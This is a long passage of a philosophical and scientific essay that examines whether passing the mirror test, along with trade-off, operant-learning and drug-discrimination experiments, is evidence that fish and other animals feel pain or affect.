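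Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler think the important ability is comparing two mental models of the same thing, in this case the animal's model of itself as it actually is and its model of the figure in the mirror. They allow the first model to come from sight. In one study, infants did worse at recognising themselves when experimenters had secretly changed their clothing before marking them, but those who had a chance to see what they were wearing did much better. So the infants were partly comparing the figure in the mirror with how they expected to look. On this account, an animal might recognise itself with little or no help from proprioception, so passing the test would be evidence of bodily awareness only if we knew that the animal had used proprioception.

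Boyle thinks both accounts are incomplete because they do not explain why monkeys fail. Monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden food, and even to guide a hand they cannot see directly. They can also see much of their own bodies. They seem to have the information they need, yet they don't conclude that the monkey in the mirror is themselves.

Boyle's explanation is that this conclusion is a difficult kind of thought. A hungry animal doesn't have to work out who is hungry, because hunger gives it information only about itself, but a reflection could be of anyone. Boyle compares the animal's problem to that of Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows a trail of footprints round a thicket until Christopher Robin tells him that the footprints are his own. Pooh already knows about himself and about the maker of the footprints, but has to realise that they are the same individual. To pass the mirror test, an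 animal similarly has to think something like "that's me". This requires it to represent itself in a certain way, but not to have any additional kind of experience, such as pain or smell. Whether such a thought has to be conscious is a separate question.

Kohda and colleagues argue that wrasse recognise themselves by a stored mental image of their own faces. A photograph doesn't move, so a fish that recognises itself in one can't be doing it by matching movements. The researchers suggest that the fish first match their own movements to those in the mirror, then learn the face and rely on that. They conclude that wrasse have private self-awareness, meaning awareness of their own mental states, as well as public self-awareness, meaning awareness of features that others can also observe.

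That conclusion goes beyond the photographic evidence. Alain Morin, whose distinction they use, counts physical appearance as a public feature. The fish may have a mental image, but the image is of a face that other fish can see. A wrasse could remember its face without being aware of its memories, intentions or feelings. The photographs therefore support slightly more than movement matching, but much less than introspection in Gallup's sense.

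None of these accounts requires felt affect for passing, which supports the part of the third premise that matters most to Mason and Lavery. The photographs complicate what they write about bodily awareness, because a fish that has learned its own face may no longer need to match movements when it sees a mark. Passing would then depend on proprioception mainly because the fish used it earlier to learn its face and still needs it to move its throat against a rock.

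### Could something without experience pass?

All these accounts describe information that the animal must have and use. Mason and Lavery also say that it must be aware of what it sees and of how its body moves. They quote David McFarland's description of an animal recognising that what it sees matches its "kinaesthetic experience". The description assumes that the animal has such an experience, but an animal might compare visual signals with signals from its muscles without being aware of either.

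A robot could pass Gallup's mirror test with a camera, sensors in its joints and a program that compares its movements with those in the camera's picture. When a shape moves in time with the robot for long enough, the program labels the shape as the robot's own body and stores an image of it. If a red patch later appears on the shape, the program calculates where the patch is on the robot's body and moves an arm to touch it. The robot would have two models to compare and a stored image of itself, but each step is an ordinary computation, and few people would conclude that the robot saw red or felt its arm move.

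The robot shows that passing doesn't guarantee experience, but passing can still be evidence of experience in a fish. An engineer programmed the robot for this task, whereas wrasse did not evolve with mirrors and must use abilities they have for other purposes. If people have those abilities only when they are conscious of what they see, a wrasse's passing is evidence that it sees consciously. In the worked example with 100 species, 10% of the species that don't see consciously passed the test anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on the real percentage, which we can't estimate from a robot.

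Mason and Lavery recommend checking, for any proposed sign of consciousness, whether people can show it when they are unaware of the stimulus. They suggest, for example, giving people a visual task designed for crows and asking them what they can see. Similar experiments on people might show whether passing the mirror test requires awareness of the reflection.

In the experiment, participants could move one hand out of sight while several unfamiliar shapes moved on a screen, one of them copying the hand. An ordinary mirror would not work because adults already know their own faces and how mirrors work. A mark would sometimes appear on the shape that copied the hand, and touching the matching place on the hand would remove it. In some trials, the experimenters would hide the shapes from awareness by masking them or showing them in the blind field of people with blindsight. After each trial,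 participants would report whether they saw anything and whether they felt they controlled one of the shapes.

If people touched the right place while reporting that they saw nothing, conscious vision would not be necessary. If they reported seeing the shapes but had no sense that one followed their hand, and still touched the right place, they would have used the match between the shape's movement and their hand's without being aware of it. Conscious proprioception would need a separate test, perhaps with people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are.

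There is some reason to expect people to fail without awareness. Mason and Lavery note that people responding to stimuli they can't detect are right 60 or 70% of the time at best, and are often unwilling to bet on their answers. People in blindsight experiments are also usually asked to guess, whereas wrasse scrape themselves without being prompted. This difference matters only if the experiment requires an unprompted action, so participants should not be told when to reach. If people failed, an unconscious explanation of the fish's behavior would be less likely but still possible, since a fish's brain might do unconsciously what a human brain does only consciously.

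The third premise is partly right. To pass, an animal must use visual information, and probably information about movement, at least while it is learning. Mason and Lavery have not shown that either kind of information must be conscious, and their description of the result as "strong evidence" of awareness depends on an experiment that has not yet been done.

### Why failing shows little

Human babies fail the mirror test for most of their first two years, and few people doubt that they can see. Failing is therefore poor evidence that a creature has no experience, and it is not even good evidence that the creature can't recognise itself.

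Only about 40% of tested chimpanzees pass. Suppose that every chimpanzee can recognise itself and that the rest fail for other reasons, such as lack of interest. Suppose also that another species has a 0.5 probability of having the ability, and that its members would pass at the same rate if they had it. One failure would lower that probability to about 0.38. Five failures would lower it to about 0.07, but only if animals with the ability fail independently of one another. If the whole species shares a habit that prevents it from passing, testing more individuals adds very little evidence.

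A habit of avoiding eye contact may cause an animal to fail the mirror test. Gorillas usually don't look each other in the face, and they failed many early tests. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed, and one explanation is that she had not learned to look away. Rhesus monkeys also avoid eye contact, which might prevent them from studying their reflections.

Other species rely less on sight. Dogs show little interest in mirrors, but they spend longer sniffing their own urine mixed with an unfamiliar smell than sniffing either one alone. De Waal suggests including tests like this in a larger set. The dogs' behaviour resembles an interest in a mark, but a dog could notice that a familiar smell has changed without recognising the smell as its own.

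An animal may also fail because it sees the mark but doesn't care about it. If Kohda's group had used only blue and green marks, it would have concluded that wrasse fail the test. Chimpanzees also soon lose interest in a meaningless mark. But *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* describes a control that checked separately whether gorillas were interested in such marks and motivated to touch them. They were, but they still didn't use the mirror to find the marks they couldn't see directly. Lack of motivation is therefore a poor explanation for those gorillas' failure, though they could have avoided looking at the face in the mirror.

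In a 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues propose that many species that fail the mirror test do recognise themselves. Pigs, some monkeys and several birds can use a mirror to find things, and Kohda and colleagues take this as a sign that the animals have already worked out whose reflection they see. Boyle and de Waal take the same behaviour as evidence that an animal can understand mirrors without recognising itself.

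Marmosets are a difficult case for the review's proposal. Researchers put a spot of chocolate cream, a food marmosets love, on animals that had already learned to find hidden food with a mirror. The marmosets tried to lick the chocolate off the reflection. Kohda and colleagues point out that nobody had first trained them to eat chocolate off parts of their bodies that they could see, but acknowledge that an animal may be able to use a mirror as a tool without recognising itself in it.

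## What the mirror test can show about affect

On every account of how animals pass the mirror test, an animal could pass without feeling anything good or bad. Passing might still be evidence of felt affect, and there are four arguments for this. The first starts from the animal's motive for touching the mark, and the second from what researchers include in the term "self-awareness". The third relies on the emotions that children begin to show at about the age when they recognise themselves in a mirror. The fourth is that an animal that passes must have some experience, and an animal with some experience may well feel pain.

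### Why wrasse scrape at brown marks

Wrasse scrape at a brown spot on their throats but ignore blue and green ones. Kohda and colleagues think this is because the brown spot looks like a gnathiid isopod, the main kind of parasite on reef fish in the Indo-Pacific, and so looks harmful.

The speck's colour can't fully explain the scraping, because a wrasse treats a brown speck on another fish as food. If the wrasse recognises its reflection, it is responding differently to the same speck on its own throat, which suggests that its brain assigns a value to having one there. That value is probably negative, though the fish might conceivably be trying to dislodge food it can't reach.

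It is much less clear whether the fish feels anything about the spot. Mason and Lavery describe how a rat whose cerebrum has been surgically removed will turn to an injury, lick or bite it, squeal and try to escape, but go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. They assume that these rats feel nothing, so they don't accept tending a wound as evidence of pain. Scraping at the spot is even weaker evidence, since the shallow mark doesn't seem to hurt.

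The scraping suggests that what the fish sees affects what it values. To be bothered by the spot, the fish would also have to experience that value, and the mark test doesn't measure this. The thirsty students who drank less after being shown hidden angry faces, for example, valued the drink less without reporting a worse mood. A lasting change in behaviour would be more informative than scraping, which the wrasse did only about twice an hour. After an injury, rats with intact brains stay still, keep licking the wound and avoid the experimenter, and researchers could look for similar lasting changes in marked fish.

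Motives for responding to the mark also differ between species. Chimpanzees and toddlers touch marks that have no significance for them, probably out of curiosity. So even if scraping were good evidence that a wrasse is bothered by the mark, passing the test would not in general be evidence that an animal is bothered.

### What "private self-awareness" includes

Kohda and colleagues attribute private self-awareness to wrasse, but their experiments tested only whether the fish recognised pictures of themselves. Their definition of private self-awareness, taken from the psychologist Alain Morin, includes awareness of one's emotions, physiological sensations, perceptions, goals and motives. An animal can't be aware of sensations it doesn't have, so private self-awareness in this sense would imply that wrasse have sensations, presumably including pain. The experiments did not test for awareness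 of sensations, so they don't establish this.

It is a mistake to assume that the examples in a list always occur together. Just as someone who plays a stringed instrument doesn't necessarily play the harp, a fish with a mental image of its own face isn't necessarily aware of any emotion.

Morin himself objected to Kohda and colleagues' conclusion. In *Self-awareness in fish?*, he wrote that a mental image of the face would be "one single, tiny, aspect of private self-awareness" and would not show whether fish have access to their emotions, sensations or memories (Morin, 2023). He also doubted that the fish had used an image at all. The researchers measured only scraping and attacks, and a mechanism nobody has thought of yet might explain both.

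Kobayashi and colleagues, from the same research group, acknowledged in 2024 that the photographs had revealed only one aspect of private self-awareness. Kohda and colleagues were less careful in their 2025 review, where they wrote that an animal with private self-awareness has mental states but didn't specify which ones. They made no claim about pain, but a reader who looks up the definition could easily read one into it.

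The word "self" can also make evidence of self-recognition seem like evidence of affect. Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, describe the self as a pattern with several dimensions. Affect is one of them, and self-recognition belongs to another, along with memory and conceptual understanding. If affect is part of the self, then "this fish has a self" sounds like a claim about affect. But on their account no dimension is essential, and an animal may have only some of them. They suggest, for instance, that ants may have affective states driven by pheromones but probably can't reflect on themselves. They assume that the dimensions can occur separately, so their framework can't show how often affect and self-recognition occur together.

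### Embarrassment and sympathy in toddlers

Children in Western countries usually start to pass the mark test between 18 and 24 months, and many start to look embarrassed at about the same age. In 1989 Michael Lewis and colleagues reported two studies of whether the two are related, one with 27 children aged 9 to 24 months and one with 44 children whose average age was 22 months. They used a mark test to identify which children recognised themselves, then put the children in situations meant to cause embarrassment or wariness. Self-recognition was related to embarrassment but not to wariness.

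The usual explanation is that embarrassment requires a child to think of itself as something other people look at. But embarrassment may begin much earlier. Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, review recent studies in which babies in their first months responded to adults' praise with coy smiles, turning their eyes or head away as they smiled. Nikolić and Hepach caution that the babies may have been overstimulated or reacting to the pleasant tone of the situation, and they call for better-controlled experiments. If the smiles do express embarrassment, then at least one form of it doesn't require mirror self-recognition.

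Self-recognition is also associated with comforting others. The psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler gave 36 children aged 14 to 22 months a mark test in one session and had them meet a person who showed grief in another. Only children who recognised themselves tried to help. Across experiments with 126 children, almost all those who recognised themselves showed compassion and tried to help, while the others looked perplexed or stayed indifferent. Bischof-Köhler argues that a child can catch another person's distress without understanding whose it is, but must separate the other person's feelings from its own to sympathise. However, self-recognition and comforting both develop quickly at this age, so part of the association may only reflect that older children are better at both.

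Even if these associations are strong, they can't show whether creatures that pass the mirror test are more likely to feel anything than those that fail, because all the children studied could already feel, including those who failed. Babies cry when a nurse pricks their heel for a blood test, well over a year before they recognise themselves, and few people doubt that a one-year-old with a burnt hand is in pain. The studies suggest only that if a wrasse feels anything at all, its ability to recognise itself might make it somewhat more likely to have emotions about itself.

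Outside these samples the associations look weaker. Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware* notes that children as old as six in some non-Western countries struggle with the mark test, probably for reasons other than lacking a sense of self. Rats, which are not known to recognise themselves in mirrors, will free a trapped cage-mate, and Laurenzi and colleagues count this as empathy. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, 2026) rejects the idea that a species either has empathy or lacks it, and instead compares the profiles of rodents, apes, canids and corvids. A toddler's attempt to comfort somebody might depend on self-recognition even if a rat's rescue of its cage-mate doesn't.

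### Suffering and knowing that one suffers

Lori Marino and Diana Reiss, who ran the mark test on dolphins, argue that it is wrong to keep animals in captivity if they are as self-aware as passing the test suggests. According to Nautilus, the reasoning is that such animals can suffer and can also think to themselves "I am suffering". These are separate claims, and self-recognition is relevant mainly to the second.

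In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes having a mental state from being aware that one has it. If a newborn can feel pain before she has any awareness of herself, she hurts without being aware that the pain is hers. DeGrazia thinks that once a creature is aware of itself as a distinct being with feelings, it will ordinarily be aware of its pains. So if we already knew that wrasse feel pain, the mirror result might be a reason to think they are aware of it, but the result can't show that they feel pain in the first place.

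An animal may also be aware of some of its mental states without recognising its reflection. DeGrazia describes experiments in which monkeys, which usually fail the mirror test, used a joystick to answer questions about patterns on a screen. They received food for right answers and an unwelcome delay for wrong ones. Once they learned that they could skip a question, they often skipped the difficult ones, as if they knew they were unsure. They still did this when the food and delays came only after a series of questions, which makes it harder to explain the skipping as a habit learned from the result of each answer. But being unsure about a pattern isn't painful, and even a perfect test of introspection would test for affect only if the animal was introspecting on something that felt good or bad.

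After her companion repeatedly refused her juice, Koko, a gorilla who passed the mirror test, drank water through a straw from a pan on the floor and reportedly signed "sad elephant". DeGrazia thinks that such anecdotes, if accurate, strongly suggest that she was aware of her feelings. The evidence for her sadness is what she signed and when, and it doesn't depend on her having passed the mirror test.

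Browning and Veit define suffering as severe or prolonged experience of negative states such as pain, fear or distress, which requires no self-awareness. They also write that all self-aware animals are conscious, which follows from their definition of self-awareness as a kind of experience. This claim applies to wrasse only if passing the mirror test requires that kind of self-awareness, and Browning and Veit suspect that many such tests detect a more basic ability to tell oneself from one's surroundings.

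Knowing that one suffers could still matter morally. Browning and Veit trace to Aquinas the view that animal suffering counts for less because animals don't experience it rationally. Someone who held this view might conclude from the mirror result that any pain a wrasse feels counts for more than they had thought, but they would still need other evidence that it feels pain.

### Evidence against having no experience at all

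The remaining connection is the indirect one, through a general capacity for experience. If passing the test requires conscious sight, people who doubt that fish experience anything should think pain in fish more likely when fish pass, as in the invented group of 100 species. Only this one of the four connections makes passing the test itself a reason to think pain more likely.

The sceptics' argument from the missing cortex applies to all fish, so one species that sees consciously is enough to damage it. That species is weaker evidence about any other particular fish, such as a bass. The wrasse might have some unusual ability that makes conscious sight possible, perhaps because it has up to 3,000 encounters a day with the fish it cleans. But Kohda and colleagues note that its brain is average-sized for a fish of its weight. They propose that private self-awareness was already present in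 the common ancestor of bony fish and land vertebrates. If so, a bass probably has it too, but the evidence comes from very few branches of the family tree.

Any other task that fish can do and that requires conscious sight would count against the sceptics in the same way as the mirror test.

### The mirror test with a biting parasite

Mason and Lavery don't think the ordinary mirror test can detect affect, so they propose a "mirror test with biting parasite". The animal first gets used to a mirror. Over several trials, researchers put two different marks on a part of its body that it can see only by reflection, such as its head. One mark, such as a black triangle, comes with discomfort or pain, while the other, such as a white circle, does not. The marks swap roles for some animals, in case one looks more alarming than the other.

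In the final stage, the researchers put a mark, now painless, on a part of the body that the animal can see directly, such as a fish's tail. As a control, they also put the mark on an object or the side of the tank. They then test whether the animal reacts differently to the triangle and the circle when the shapes are on its own body.

The fish has never seen either mark directly on itself. If it scrapes at the triangle and leaves the circle alone, it must have connected the harm to its head with a shape it saw in the mirror. But it could have made that connection without recognising itself. Because its head hurt whenever a triangle was in view, it might have become wary of triangles anywhere, which is why the marks on the tank matter.

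| What the fish does in the final stage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scrapes at the triangle on its tail, but ignores the circle and the triangle on the tank | It learned that a triangle on its own body goes with harm |
| Reacts to the triangle wherever it is | It learned that triangles go with harm, which doesn't require self-recognition |
| Scrapes at both marks on its tail | It tries to remove any mark, or doesn't distinguish these two |
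| Ignores both marks | It learned nothing, didn't apply what it learned to its tail, or noticed that its tail didn't hurt |

Given the last row, failure would be poor evidence against pain. A person whose hat once pinched may not mind a scarf of the same pattern. The first two rows could also be hard to tell apart, because a fish can swim away from a triangle on the glass but not from one on its tail. Researchers would have to check whether the fish avoided the glass, as well as whether it scraped.

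A fish that felt nothing could still produce the result in the first row. Learning that one signal comes with harm and another doesn't is a form of Pavlovian conditioning, and Mason and Lavery themselves argue that such learning does not generally require consciousness. They cite an experiment in which cats without a cerebrum slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, then learned the reverse when the experimenters switched the tones. They also cite people who learned to associate shocks with pictures they couldn't consciously see, but this evidence is less relevant here because those people were aware of the shocks.

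A fish might therefore recognise itself, see the triangle consciously, and learn from the damage without feeling it. The robot that passed the ordinary mirror test could pass this one too if an engineer gave it a damage sensor. Its program would record that the sensor was active when the triangle was on the robot's head, and would later move an arm to remove a triangle from somewhere else. The affective part of the new test is learning from damage, which Mason and Lavery think unconscious animals can do.

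A more demanding test would put both marks on the fish at once, on opposite sides of its head, and make only the triangle hurt. The fish could then tell which mark hurt only by matching the place of the injury to a place on its reflection, so information about the damage would have to reach whatever system recognises the reflection. On global workspace theory, this would be some reason to think the fish consciously sensed the damage, provided the matching takes place in the workspace. But the fish would need to know only where the damage was. Patients on morphine who feel a pain without much minding it could presumably pick out the right mark too.

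Researchers could also run a version of the biting-parasite test on people, pairing one of two marks with a pulse of heat too weak for them to notice. If people later removed that mark and left the other one, the test could not show that a fish had felt pain. If they did so only after pulses they found unpleasant, a positive result in fish would be much harder to dismiss as evidence of pain.

### Monkeys trained with an irritating laser

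In 2015, before Mason and Lavery made their proposal, Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues in Shanghai ran an experiment with some of the same features. They used an irritating light to train rhesus monkeys, which normally fail the mark test. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017) describes the method. A monkey sat facing a mirror in a chair that kept its head still, and a high-powered laser put a red spot that felt hot on its face. The monkey received food for touching the spot. After 12 to 38 days of training, monkeys touched the spot up to 95% of the time, and the behaviour continued without the heat or the food.

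The monkeys also did things nobody had trained them to do. According to the Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* (2015), five of the seven touched a mark on their face or ear and then looked at or smelled their fingers. They also used mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see.

In Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, Gallup called the study "fundamentally flawed" because it showed only that monkeys could learn a response. He said he could probably train a pigeon to pick the right answers in an entrance exam for graduate school. One control counts against the simplest version of his objection, that the monkeys had just learned to touch themselves whenever they saw a monkey with a spot. Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* reports that the researchers put trained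 monkeys in a cage with a marked, untrained monkey. The trained monkeys rubbed and licked the other monkey's mark and did not paw at their own faces.

In 2017 the group published a version without the heat. A weak laser put a spot on a flat board, and the monkey received food for finding the spot using a mirror. After two to four weeks the monkeys were right every time, and they then used the mirror to touch marks on their own faces. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017) suggested that untrained monkeys may fail because they can't connect what they see in a mirror with the positions of their own limbs, rather than because they lack awareness of their bodies. In Popular Science, the researcher Paukner suggested more cautiously that the training had changed the monkeys' understanding of mirrors rather than their sense of themselves.

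Food rewards may not be necessary either. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes a Japanese macaque trained in front of a full-length mirror, where an experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs. She received no reward for touching herself, though the experimenters occasionally gave her food to keep her calm. She later touched places on her body where she could see a laser spot only in the mirror.

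Monkeys learned to pass the mirror test after training with irritating heat, with a spot on a board, and with gentle touch. Someone who saw only the final test could not tell which training a monkey had received, or whether it had been unpleasant. Mason and Lavery's two-mark design is better in this respect, because a difference in how a monkey or fish reacted to the two marks could be attributed to the harm, though still not to a feeling.

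The heat could train the monkeys only because they could already sense it while they were still failing the mirror test. If it hurt them, it presumably hurt from the first day to the last. The fact that they learned to recognise themselves a few weeks later is therefore not new evidence that they felt pain.

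## Tests designed to detect felt affect

A test for affect itself avoids the weak inference from one component of consciousness to another. But much of the behaviour that looks like pain or pleasure also occurs in organisms that hardly anyone thinks can feel. Mason and Lavery therefore start by ruling out responses that also occur in things without feeling. They argue that such responses cannot by themselves show that a fish feels anything.

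They compare fish with four groups, which they call S.P.U.D. subjects: spines, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate animals. A decerebrate animal has had its cerebrum surgically removed. In rodents the operation also removes the thalamus, leaving little more than the brainstem and cerebellum.

| Group | Why Mason and Lavery think feeling is absent | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and single-celled organisms | They have no nervous system | *Paramecium*, after receiving shocks together with a vibration, jerks backwards at the vibration alone |
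| Spinal cords cut off from the brain | In animals that have brains, experience depends on the brain | A rat's cord learns to keep a hind leg raised to avoid shocks, then learns faster with the other leg |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds | In these animals, experience depends on the cerebrum | Chicks make contentment calls when warm and distress calls when cold |
| People unaware of a stimulus | They report no experience of it | Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small for them to feel |

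Painkillers can reduce reactions in plants as well as animals. *Mimosa* leaves close when something touches them, and they react less to a lit match after being sprayed with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. On these grounds, Mason and Lavery reject much of the usual evidence for fish pain, including that trout rock after a noxious stimulus, that painkillers reduce such reactions, and that fish can learn where they will receive a shock. They argue that a fish could show all of these responses without being sentient.

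### Whether the method rules out too much

The decerebrate animals are the most disputed group. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support experience without a cortex. He pointed to children born without most of their cerebral hemispheres, who still smile, laugh and cry at what happens around them. Mark Solms also traces feeling to the brainstem, whereas Joseph LeDoux expects feeling to require the cortex.

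The children Merker describes are not decerebrate in Mason and Lavery's sense, because they usually keep the thalamus. Researchers already treat the two conditions differently in animals. They must anaesthetise a rat that has lost only its cortex before further surgery, but they generally assume that a decerebrate rat feels no pain. If Solms is right that the brainstem is enough for felt affect, a decerebrate rat that squeals and licks its wound may feel pain.

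Many of Mason and Lavery's exclusions don't depend on evidence from decerebrate animals. Spinal cords withdraw limbs and learn to avoid shocks, and people can learn to associate a shock with a picture they don't consciously see. But the evidence that an animal can tend a wound, cry out or make complicated attempts to escape without feeling does come from decerebrate animals. Anyone who agrees with Solms should treat these behaviors as possible signs of pain again.

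Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, mention a human case that shows how hard it is to tell whether an emotion is felt. When stimulated, a patient diagnosed as vegetative screamed and clenched their teeth, and their blood pressure rose. The researchers interpreted this as rage without experience, but someone who thinks the brainstem can produce feelings could interpret the same response as felt rage.

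Even if Mason and Lavery are right about all four groups, a response that can occur without feeling may be more common in animals that feel. Suppose that 80% of species with felt affect tend their wounds, and 40% of species without it do. Seeing a fish tend a wound should raise the probability that it has felt affect from 0.35 to about 0.52. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 0.81. But if one unconscious system for dealing with injury produces all three, the second and third may add almost no evidence.

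Mason and Lavery write that responses equally consistent with awareness and its absence have little or no value as evidence, however many there are. This is correct if the responses are equally likely with or without awareness. But the *Paramecium* experiment shows only that a kind of learning is possible without feeling, not how often we would find it in fish that felt nothing. Simple withdrawal is probably about as common in fish that feel pain as in fish that don't, since moving away from harm benefits both. The difference could be larger for more elaborate responses.

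The method also cannot show that a response requires feeling. For example, no plant or spinal cord can play chess, but a computer can. Mason and Lavery therefore also check whether people make the response only when they report a feeling, and if so, what kind.

### Weighing a reward against a discomfort

Rats will put up with a colder chamber for a sweeter drink. Birch and colleagues think it is relevant that the rats compare a taste with air temperature, because researchers have often linked combining different senses to consciousness. They add that combining senses may not strictly require consciousness.

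Some of the best experiments used hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews several in which researchers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one, they raised the voltage until the crab came out. Crabs in a type of shell they liked came out at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a type they liked less came out at 15.0 volts. In another, 95% of crabs left their shells when the water had no added smell, 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal, and 41% when it smelled of a predator.

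Elwood concludes that the crabs were making decisions, because a reflex would not take account of the quality of the shell or the risk outside it. This isn't quite enough to show feeling, because a reaction can depend on circumstances without it. Decerebrate rats, for example, take more sugar solution when they are hungry. Lasting effects are harder to dismiss. Crabs that had received shocks were still readier to move into a new shell a day later. In other experiments, crayfish and amphipods (small shrimp-like crustaceans) that received shocks in the open used dark shelters more afterwards. So a crustacean's response to shocks depends on where they happened, and isn't simply to avoid the dark.

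There is similar evidence from fish. According to Faunalytics' *Challenging Fish Sentience Denial With Science*, goldfish avoid the part of a tank where they received a shock, even when it is the only part with food.

To make such choices, an animal needs a way to compare very different things. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that felt pleasure provides the common scale. But a delivery robot can weigh a detour against the charge left in its battery, and nobody supposes the detour is unpleasant for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, similarly says that Cabanac's idea may explain how animals choose but doesn't establish that all such choices involve conscious pleasure. Elwood also says that the trade-offs are consistent with pain but don't prove it.

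Trade-offs are more relevant to pain than the mirror test is because they are evidence that the animal has valenced states, though they don't show whether it feels them. Paul and colleagues recommend finding out whether people need conscious affect to make such trade-offs. For example, experimenters could pay people small sums to press a button that also warms their skin, sometimes too slightly for them to notice. If people gave up money to avoid warmth they couldn't feel, such trade-offs would not require conscious affect. If they gave it up only when the warmth felt unpleasant, the behaviour of the crabs and goldfish would be better evidence of pain.

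### Learning a new action

A spinal cord that learns to hold up a leg is adjusting a reflex it already had. Mason and Lavery use "operant learning" to mean that an animal acquires an arbitrary action, one it would not otherwise perform, because of the action's results. They know of little evidence that any of their four groups can do this. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, whereas rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. The decerebrate rats might have failed because such learning requires feeling, and feeling requires the thalamus or other structures that the other rats kept. They might also have failed because climbing out of a tank requires more of the brain than they had left.

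If operant learning required felt affect, some fish would already have passed this test. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and barramundi to touch targets. Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. In the most impressive example, a pair of lights signaled either shock or safety, depending on whether they matched, and goldfish learned to jump over a hurdle to change the lights to the safe signal.

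Researchers have tested in people whether this kind of learning requires awareness. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) reported that people could learn from hidden symbols when to gamble for money. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared.

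Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, found no evidence of such monitoring without awareness. They showed volunteers a symbol masked by visual noise before and after it, then gave them two seconds to decide whether to press a key. Pressing won a token after one symbol and lost a token after the other. After each choice, the volunteers reported whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they were guessing. They sometimes saw the symbol despite the masking, so the researchers could compare those trials with the ones on which they didn't.

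Skora and colleagues also recorded the volunteers' heartbeats. When people are learning a task, their hearts normally slow more after a mistake than after a success. This happened when the volunteers had seen the symbol, but when they had not, their hearts responded in the same way to wins and losses. The researchers suggest that the brain may be unable to learn what an unseen symbol is worth.

However, the volunteers could always see the token they had won or lost. The experiment therefore tests whether people need to see a cue, not whether they need to feel anything about a reward. If an animal passed a version of it, this could at most be evidence of conscious vision, so the experiment has the same problem as the mirror test, even though it involves rewards and punishments.

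*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* comes closer to hiding the reward. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area. When they found it, a visual signal appeared that they had learned to associate with juice. The signal strengthened the eye movements that had produced it, even when it appeared in the blind part of their visual field, although in that case the monkeys kept searching, as if unsure they had found the area. They learned from a sign of reward that they apparently didn't see, but they had presumably tasted and enjoyed the juice itself.

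To test affect, an experiment has to hide the reward or punishment. Mason and Lavery suggest giving people a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One would deliver a reward below the threshold of awareness, such as a tiny dose of a pleasant drug. Another would deliver a hidden punishment, and the third would do nothing. If people never came to prefer the one that delivered the reward, this would be consistent with the idea that operant learning requires feeling.

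One earlier experiment suggests that people might learn from changes in heat that they don't feel. Participants believed that their task was to keep the temperature of a device steady against their hand, while changes in heat were actually training them to tolerate higher temperatures. They learned to do so whether or not they could report the changes. But someone can feel a change in heat without being able to report it afterwards.

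A failure to learn would also be hard to interpret, because a reward too weak to be noticed may also be too weak to produce learning. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing felt and unfelt stimuli that produce equal reactions in the body. In the experiments on partly blind patients, a face paired with a scream increased startle equally on both sides of the visual field, although the patients' feelings differed between the two sides. If people learned a new action equally well from two such stimuli, one felt and one not, learning that action would be poor evidence of feeling in a fish.

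Goal-directed learning, a more flexible form of operant learning, may be a better candidate. An animal that learns this way knows which reward an action brings and how much it currently wants that reward. If it presses one lever for food and another for water, it will favour the water lever when thirsty. Paul and colleagues discuss the idea that conscious affect brings these two kinds of information together. They say it is unknown whether people need conscious affect to combine them, or which species can do so.

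### Reporting a state with a lever

People with blindsight can often guess correctly about stimuli they report not seeing, but they have little confidence in their guesses. Animals can't report their states in words, but researchers can train them to press different levers depending on their internal state. Researchers have long used this method, called drug discrimination, to study psychoactive drugs.

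*Next-Generation Psychedelic Drug Development* describes the procedure. On some days a rat receives a drug, and only one of two levers produces food. On other days it receives an injection without the drug, and only the other lever works. Nothing outside the rat indicates which lever to press, so it has to use the drug's effects as the cue. After many sessions, rats can choose correctly at least 90% of the time.

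Mason and Lavery find the results compelling, especially those from rats. Rats trained to press a lever after receiving a drug sometimes press it when something else has probably put them in a similar state. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever after receiving PTZ, a drug that causes anxiety in people. When they later met a cat, they pressed the same lever. Drugs that relieve anxiety stopped them from recognising PTZ. In another experiment, rats learned to press a lever when they had a hangover from alcohol. They also pressed it during withdrawal from morphine, and when the experimenters shifted their day by eight hours, the equivalent of jet lag.

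A lever press of this kind is an arbitrary action, unlike a squeal, and the rat uses it to classify its own state. The lever press is therefore better evidence that information about the state is widely available in the brain than a trade-off would be. On global workspace theory, such availability would be some reason to think the state is conscious.

But a blindsight patient can also classify things by guessing, and decerebrate pigeons can use a coloured light to tell whether pecking will produce food. Mason and Lavery propose several safeguards. Unaware people get about 70% correct at best, so researchers could require more than 90%. They could also penalise mistakes, add a third lever that lets the animal decline to answer, impose a delay before it responds, and change which actions it chooses between.

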